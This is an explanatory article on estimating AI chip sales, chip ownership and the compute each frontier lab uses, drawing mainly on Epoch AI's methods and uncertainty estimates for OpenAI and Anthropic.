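# Tracking AI chip purchases as evidence of AI progress and of the race between labs

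## What is AI compute, and why do people count it?

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic in neural networks. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, use hundreds of thousands of these chips. Researchers, investors, governments and rival labs try to count them because a large purchase may be an early sign of a more capable model. Nearly all their counts are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales and labs rarely disclose what chips they use.

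### Chips and operations

A neural network stores what it has learned as a very long list of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already worked this way, because drawing a video game takes the same sort of bulk arithmetic. Nvidia, which designs GPUs, became the largest seller of AI chips. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), GPUs use tens of thousands of computing cores for this parallel work. Google and Amazon have their own AI chips, called the TPU and Trainium.

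Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in 8 bits (binary digits), according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a reference page from the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The chip runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Labs often accept less precise numbers to gain speed.

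People use the word "compute" both for how fast a fleet of chips can calculate and for the total number of calculations used to train a model. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at full speed would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about six days. No real run goes at full speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes much of the public data on AI chips, assumes that the main phase of training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. At those rates, the run would take about 17 to 39 days.

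A fleet's size therefore limits what a lab can train and how soon, but doesn't determine what it does train. A lab with the capacity of a million H100s could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It could also put most of those chips into a single much larger run, and the fleet would look the same from outside either way.

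### H100-equivalents

Fleets mix fast and slow chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. People usually count in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google Cloud's own specification, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, lists a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second for the TPUv7, Google's seventh-generation TPU.

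4,614 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.3

A million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. A million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which each run at 1,299 trillion operations per second, count as about 660,000 H100e.

This unit measures a chip's rated performance, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls an "imperfect proxy" for what chips do in practice. It leaves out memory, which limits how fast numbers reach the chip and so how fast it can calculate. It also leaves out networking, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, and it ignores how much of the peak speed the software gets out of the hardware. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports five months of tests on a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD that should have had a large advantage over the H100 on specifications and cost. It concludes that the AMD chip's paper specifications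 did not represent its real-world performance.

Measuring compute in H100e can introduce a large error. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Relying on H100e alone would have missed much of the growth in capacity for running agents. H100e is probably good enough for comparing two labs with similar chips at the same date, and it is the most widely used unit in public estimates.

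### Gigawatts

The second common unit is electrical power. Companies that keep their chip counts private sometimes disclose their capacity in gigawatts, and the equipment that powers and cools a data center is visible from outside. OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

A gigawatt figure for a data center can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that the servers and their networking equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at data centers run by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon) and 1.4 times elsewhere. At the 1.4 ratio, a site with one gigawatt of facility power would have only about 0.7 gigawatts for computing.

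Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from a site's power. An H100 in a typical server accounts for 1,275 watts, including its share of the power for ordinary processors, memory and fans. Adding 14% for the remaining IT equipment raises the total to about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000 H100s. Nvidia's later GB200 systems need about 2,090 watts per GPU, but each GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, so the same gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100e. An outsider who doesn't know which generation of chips a site holds can therefore be wrong about its compute by nearly a factor of two.

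Compute estimates also depend on whether a power figure refers to IT power or facility power. OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts did not make clear which it meant. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power, which leads to an estimate of around 1.7 million H100e. If it meant facility power, the estimate falls to just over a million.

### From the factory to the lab

Several companies help make an AI chip before a lab can use it. A designer such as Nvidia first works out the chip's physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy research institute IAPS. The designer sends the layout to a chip factory, which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC does almost all of this work for AI chips. A packaging step then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory.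 Nvidia buys that memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test the finished products.

Google acquires its AI chips, called TPUs, slightly differently. It designs the overall architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales. This arrangement helps people who count chips, because Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom has to report its revenue.

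Most finished chips go to cloud companies, which must install them in data centers before they can be used. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months; by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Estimators often assume a delay of about one quarter between sale and use. Because sales are growing so fast, this assumption affects estimates of how much compute is running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e would have been running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

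AI labs usually don't own the compute they use. Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's parent company does own an enormous fleet of chips, but it rents much of the fleet to outside customers and needs more for its other products, so Google's total is a poor guide to how much DeepMind has. A lab can also rent chips from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of roughly 300,000 H100e in Memphis that belongs to the rival lab xAI, now part of SpaceX. Whether those chips count toward SpaceX's total or Anthropic's depends on whether a table lists compute by owner or by user.

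Even which chips a lab is "using" can be unclear. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, and OpenAI cannot reassign those chips to research. Whether to count them as OpenAI's compute is a judgment call, and Epoch AI estimates that how it treats such arrangements may change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

### What labs do with it

A lab uses compute for experiments, final training runs, and inference. Experiments cover trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Final training runs produce the models that the lab releases. Experiments and final training runs together make up research and development (R&D) compute.

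Final training runs account for a small share of R&D compute spending, though they get most of the public attention. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training of released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The same calculation gave 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

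In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute as in 2024, they made up about a twentieth of its compute spending. A lab's chip count is therefore a weak guide to the size of its next training run, but a better guide to how much research the lab can do and how many users it can serve.

### Why anyone counts

People count compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Researchers have measured this relationship and call the results scaling laws. As compute, data and model size grow, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. But the curve does not reliably predict when a model will be able to do a particular task, and better methods can achieve the same result with less compute, so chip purchases are only a rough guide to what models can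 do.

Developers have acted as if the finding holds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Computing performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips, which is why purchases are worth tracking.

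Compute is also far easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI. People can share an algorithm in conversation and copy a dataset easily, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers and need power. In Epoch AI's model, a data center has a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Spending on that scale tends to show up in company accounts, and satellite images show the cooling units, backup generators and substations. A company could hide a data center, for instance underground or inside another industrial building, but this would be hard at the largest scale. However, observers can't tell from a picture of a building which model the chips inside are training.

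People also treat compute as an early indicator because anyone who watches data center construction can see capacity coming well before the models that will depend on it. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a lab then needs months more to turn working chips into a released model. The indicator is limited, since a lab that has the chips can still fail to build the model.

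Researchers, market analysts and governments all count compute. Epoch AI publishes open databases. Market analysts, such as those at SemiAnalysis and the bank HSBC, estimate what Nvidia's products sell for, which lets others convert the company's revenue into numbers of chips. Governments count compute for legal purposes. The United States limits exports of chips above certain performance levels, and an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

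Labs also count each other's compute, partly for investors. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Anthropic had not disclosed a figure, so Epoch AI based its own public estimate mainly on that 1.4-gigawatt figure and widened the error bars to allow for OpenAI's possible bias.

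## How many AI chips are sold, and who owns them?

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e) by the end of 2025, and that five American companies own over 70% of that capacity. Both estimates come mainly from company accounts, and the basic method is to divide revenue by price. Most of the difficulty is in working out what the revenue came from and what the price was.

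### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its Data Center division's revenue every quarter and splits it into Compute and Networking. Compute has made up 80% to 85% of the division's revenue in recent years. Epoch AI leaves Networking out of its estimate of chip sales because it covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales treats 95% to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware and the rest as software and cloud services.

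Epoch AI then splits that money among Nvidia's different chips. Nvidia doesn't publish a consistent breakdown, so Epoch AI estimates one for each quarter from what executives say on earnings calls. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, executives reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed Hopper (the H100's generation). One quarter later, they said Blackwell was nearly 70% of Data Center compute revenue.

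Chip price estimates come from analysts and the press, and they vary. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September, the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000. Prices probably did fall between the two reports, since Nvidia had reportedly just cut them, but the estimates also differ because some cover only the chip and others include a share of the server's cost. Epoch AI therefore uses a price range for each chip and year, such as $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper chips in 2025.

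Epoch AI divides a chip's revenue by its price to estimate the number sold, then multiplies by the chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100 equivalents (H100e). It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from its range for each input, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It reports the middle result and a 90% interval, which it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

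### One quarter of Nvidia sales

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about a million AI chips from July to September 2025. Epoch's unit counts and typical prices imply chip revenue of about $39.5 billion, which the table breaks down. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, the H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the H20 is a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export rules.

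| Chip | Implied revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,100 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 876,800 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 126,800 | 1 | 126,800 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,200 | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,100 | | 2,373,200 |

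An error in the assumed prices changes the estimated total. If every chip cost 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, the same revenue would mean 11% more chips, and the quarter's total would be 2.64 million H100e. The price of the B300 matters most because B300s account for 59% of the revenue. Epoch AI puts that price between $38,000 and $49,000. Using the low end would raise the quarter's total by about 8%, and using the high end would lower it by about 7%.

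The effect of an error in the product mix depends on which chips the estimator has confused. Suppose $4 billion of the B300 revenue really came from B200s. The estimated total compute would rise by less than 2%, because the two chips deliver similar compute per dollar. The total would fall by about 3% if the $4 billion came from H100s, and by about 8% if it came from H20s, since a dollar spent on H20s buys only a fifth as much compute as a dollar spent on B300s. Getting the mix right was therefore more important in 2024, when H20s brought in about 13% of Nvidia's chip revenue, than in late 2025, when Nvidia sold hardly any.

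Nvidia has provided one good outside check on these estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through that October. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its overestimate of Hoppers partly offsets its underestimate of Blackwells, so its total in H100e is 10.7 million, 7% less than the total of about 11.6 million from Huang's figures.

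That is a good result, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's disclosure. The Blackwell figure is the fairer test, and it was 15% too low. For Nvidia, it seems reasonable to expect an error of 10% to 15%. Across the whole dataset, Epoch AI says that most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

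### Google, Amazon and AMD

Epoch AI starts its estimate for Google's TPUs from the accounts of Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom AI processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and networking chips made up the rest. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the processor revenue to Google, by far the largest customer. For 2024, Epoch AI also had a figure from Meta, the other main customer, which disclosed that it had paid Broadcom about $987 million. Meta had to disclose this only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

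Google doesn't publish what it pays per TPU, so Epoch AI builds up a price from costs. The silicon, memory, packaging and other parts of a TPUv7 cost Broadcom about $5,000. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price as gross profit, then Google pays:

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch AI allows for a profit margin of 50% to 65%, which would put the price of a TPUv7 between $10,000 and about $14,300. The same spending would buy 43% more chips at the low price than at the high one. One research firm put the price as low as $8,000, which would raise Epoch AI's count of TPUv7s by half. The split between TPU generations is also uncertain, since it relies heavily on conversations with experts. I trust the TPU count noticeably less than the Nvidia one.

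Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as Nvidia sold in the same quarter of 2025.

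The dataset's largest known error is in its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon doesn't break out its Trainium spending, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, started from two data center campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The researchers guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was 1.8 times that number, which was well below the plausible range.

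The weak step was the guess that half the chips were somewhere else. Better evidence was available. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. had considered this forecast and judged it too low. Because the Trainium2 is a fairly slow chip, the correction removed only about 700,000 H100e, or 4% of the world total.

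AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to estimate their share, which it put at 40% to 53% of data center revenue in the third quarter of 2025. An error in this estimate would matter little, because AMD's chips that quarter came to only about 200,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Nvidia's. For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly adopts other analysts' estimates. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and those from Intel and various startups, which it thinks add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

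### Checking the count against components

Another way to test the sales figures is to compare them with how many chips the industry could have made. If the estimates required more wafers, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with each processor) than the world produced, they would be too high.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates the supply of each one separately:

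- **Wafers:** TSMC publishes its revenue from each generation of manufacturing technology. In the third quarter of 2025 it earned $10.8 billion from the generation that includes Blackwell. At about $17,500 a wafer, that makes 617,000 wafers.
- **Packaging:** Industry reports put TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.
- **Memory:** The memory maker Micron put the world market for high-bandwidth memory at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

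Epoch AI estimates demand for chip components by multiplying its estimates of chips sold by the quantity of each component in a chip. It dates this demand eight to ten weeks before the sales, because components go into a chip well before it is sold. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* concludes that packaging and memory, not processor silicon, held back AI chip production in 2025.

This check is only partly independent, because the demand side uses the sales figures it is supposed to test. It can expose a large overcount, but an undercount would look like spare capacity. Components also go into chips that nobody has bought yet. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, which a count of sales leaves out.

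### Fifteen million, then twenty million

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. Epoch AI later estimated that companies sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million.

The two totals differ mostly because the later one covers more time. "More than 15 million" was also cautious, since the quarterly estimates Epoch AI had posted by late January add up to 18.1 million. Those estimates included Nvidia's sales only up to October 26, 2025, and Broadcom's up to November 2. At October's pace, Nvidia alone would have sold another 1.8 million H100e by the end of the year. Adding the additional TPU and AMD sales and subtracting 0.7 million for the Trainium correction brings the total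 close to 20 million.

The total sold by late 2026 is probably above 40 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Roughly 16 million H100e had been sold by September 2025, and applying the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 gives a rough extrapolation of about 42 million.

### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is all the capacity sold so far, and the flow is the capacity companies add each quarter. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity, which appears to mean the stock, had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it estimated that the flow had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

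Epoch AI fitted both trends to quarterly sales. This is a reasonable way to estimate growth in the stock over a long period, because if sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The two trends differ mainly because the longer period includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s and quarterly sales grew at a rate of about six times a year. Adding up the quarterly estimates gives a stock of just under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024, which means the stock roughly tripled in 2025.

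Quarterly sales are a better indicator of a slowdown than the total stock of chips. If sales had stayed flat at 4 million H100e a quarter, about their level in late 2025, the stock would still have grown by 80% in 2026. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026.

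### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish how many each customer buys.

Nvidia does disclose how much certain groups of customers buy. Through most of 2025, it said that large cloud providers accounted for about half of Data Center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five customers, now including Meta, accounted for slightly over half. The largest buyers' share had therefore fallen, since it now took five companies rather than four to make up about half of the revenue.

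Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the group's purchases among its members. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Data Center sales were about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's 19% works out to a little over 21% of Data Center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

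Epoch AI then compared these shares with each company's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. This works best for Microsoft and Meta, which mostly use Nvidia chips. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, a shrinking part of Meta's capex would have gone to Nvidia in 2025, even though AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's but went overwhelmingly to computing equipment, so Epoch AI estimated Oracle's share at 7% to 8%. Capex is much less informative for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and for Google, which also buys TPUs. Epoch AI estimated a share of about 9% for each.

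These share estimates are judgment calls, but Nvidia's disclosures limit how wrong they can be. If Amazon's real share were 15%, for example, some other company's would have to be several points lower, and Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending makes that unlikely for either of them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the five US hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from an estimated 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

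Google's share depends heavily on the estimate of its TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. That estimate has an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, which would put Google at about 22% to 27% of the world total. Google's lead looks safe across that range, because Microsoft has no comparable chip of its own and a fifth of Nvidia's output comes to less than 3 million H100e.

The intervals for two companies can overlap even when it is fairly certain which one has more chips. Epoch AI explains that each interval includes the uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies probably have more chips, and their order stays the same.

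Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, and it ignores the stakes that joint ventures and outside investors hold in some data centers. Counting every TPU as Google's will become less accurate, since Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to other customers, including Anthropic, in 2026.

### The estimates of 2024

Earlier public counts used the same reasoning with less detail. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) started from the $111 billion of Data Center revenue that Nvidia reported between early 2022 and mid-2024, and attributed about $90 billion of it to AI chips. For simplicity, it assumed that every chip sold in 2022 was an A100, the H100's predecessor, and every later one an H100. At $20,000 to $40,000 per H100, this gave roughly 3 million H100e.

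Epoch AI's current estimates for Nvidia add up to about 2.9 million over the same period. Both counts use the same revenue data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right, but the simplifications evidently had little effect on the total.

The top of the 2024 ranking has not changed. A chart of the results on Voronoi shows Google first with 1.24 million H100e, followed by Microsoft with 660,000, Meta with 400,000 and Amazon with 290,000. Google's total roughly quadrupled over the next year and a half. The estimate for Amazon became outdated fastest, because Epoch AI had left out Amazon's own chips for lack of public evidence that the company used them at scale. By the end of 2025, Amazon had about 900,000 H100e in Trainium2 chips alone, three times its total in the 2024 estimate.

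## How much compute does each leading lab use?

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each lab uses separately from how much each company owns, because ownership figures don't show use by lab. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they barely appear in a table of owners. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but neither publishes how much goes to its frontier lab, Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's figures cover the capacity available to each lab for research, training and inference, including idle chips.

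The best evidence is for OpenAI, the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Its reported capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI first estimates how much power OpenAI's chips could draw. It starts from 1,900 megawatts (MW) and adjusts for three possible errors. OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. OpenAI's own total could also be somewhat wrong, so Epoch AI multiplies it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Finally, there is the one-in-ten chance that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case the IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 MW of IT power.

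Epoch AI next estimates which types of chip OpenAI uses. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips stay in OpenAI's fleet and that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia sold that year outside China. It splits the added capacity among chip types in proportion to the total power that the chips sold of each type would draw. For example, if Nvidia had sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s at 1,000 watts each, H100s would account for 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added.

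The delay between sale and use affects this mix. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, and they do far more calculation per watt than Hoppers. Blackwells make up most of what OpenAI added in 2025 if chips go into use about two weeks after sale, but many of the additions are still Hoppers if the delay is six months. Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, and varying the delay within that range can by itself lower the estimated compute per megawatt by 17% or raise it by 16%.

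A simpler calculation, based on the chip mix and the power each chip needs, gives nearly the same answer as the full model. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. A Hopper needs about 1,453 watts and a Blackwell about 2,090, so 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell, which together count as 4.01 H100e, draw about 4,240 watts.

1,950 MW ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 460,000 groups

460,000 × 4.01 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

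Epoch AI's full model gives a higher figure, 1.74 million H100e, partly because it includes older A100s that the shortcut leaves out. It gives about 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 103,000 for the end of 2023. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Where the interval comes from

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Like the intervals for chip sales, it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. One run might use the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power with a short delay, giving about 2 million. Another might use it as facility power and divide by 1.4, giving about 1.2 million. The interval excludes the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

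This interval is narrower than the range between the worst and best cases because when one input takes an extreme value, the others usually don't. Setting the rounding error, the power definition and the accuracy factor all to the low ends of their 90% ranges would give about 1,230 MW, while only 5% of runs produce less than 1,441 MW.

The lower bound depends heavily on how likely it is that OpenAI's figure refers to facility power. A tenth of the runs assume it does, and they produce most of the lowest results. Giving this reading a higher probability would move the lower bound closer to a million. Epoch AI doubts this reading partly because it makes OpenAI's fleet look surprisingly small. That reasoning is slightly circular, so a check that doesn't use power at all is valuable.

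### OpenAI: from dollars to chips

Press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending make such a check possible. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Estimating its fleet at the end of 2025 requires the annual rate of spending at that point, rather than the total for the year. If spending grew steadily, that rate was about $24 billion a year. Dividing it by the price of running one H100e for a year gives the size of the fleet.

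From the spending data, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e, which corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. This is within 6% of the 1.74 million from the power method. The interval is wider than the power method's, at 1.14 to 2.41 million, but even its low end is above the "just over 1 million" expected if OpenAI had meant facility power. The spending data therefore support the reading that OpenAI meant IT power.

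The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), and the power method gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). If spending grew steadily, the lower figure would mean OpenAI was paying about $3 per H100e-hour when one-year H100 rentals had fallen to the low $2s. Rounding could explain a little of the gap, since 0.6 gigawatts might have been 0.65. Most of the increase in OpenAI's spending may also have come in late 2025, which would make its spending rate at the end of 2024 lower than steady growth implies.

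Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method needs more assumptions. That seems right, but the choice affects the estimated growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025, which is about 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

Nvidia told investors that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, had contributed "a meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is consistent with the estimate of 1.74 million H100e, at which OpenAI would be using about 13% of all the compute Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

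### Anthropic: a rival's number

The estimate of Anthropic's compute is weaker because its main input is the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's April 2026 memo to investors. OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it was ahead, as Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* makes clear, so it had a reason to choose a low number for Anthropic. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

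Anthropic also uses a wider variety of chips than OpenAI. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's power, with the rest going to Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. A megawatt of Trainium2s provides about 754 H100e, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and TPU mix, so Anthropic's chips average about 865 H100e per megawatt.

1,377 MW × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. The chip mix adds little to this uncertainty. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. An error in the 1.4-gigawatt figure would change the estimate by the same percentage.

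Anthropic's cloud spending suggests that number may be too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, in which case its annual spending would understate its year-end capacity. Trainium chips and TPUs are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips, and the two companies' figures may not cover the same costs.

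Late growth alone doesn't seem to be enough. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. At that rate, 1.19 million H100e would have cost Anthropic about $1.15 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's figures imply about $1.60. A discount that large is plausible for a fleet with so many cheaper chips. But if Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, $12 billion would rent only about 860,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

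Anthropic's largest known site makes a much smaller fleet unlikely. Amazon built this campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably served Anthropic too. The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips, not counting the many Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere.

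This is consistent with a total above a million, but it is a better check on the minimum than on the total. Epoch AI also used the Rainier campus to set the Trainium2 share in its model, and the campus is not evidence of how many other chips Anthropic had.

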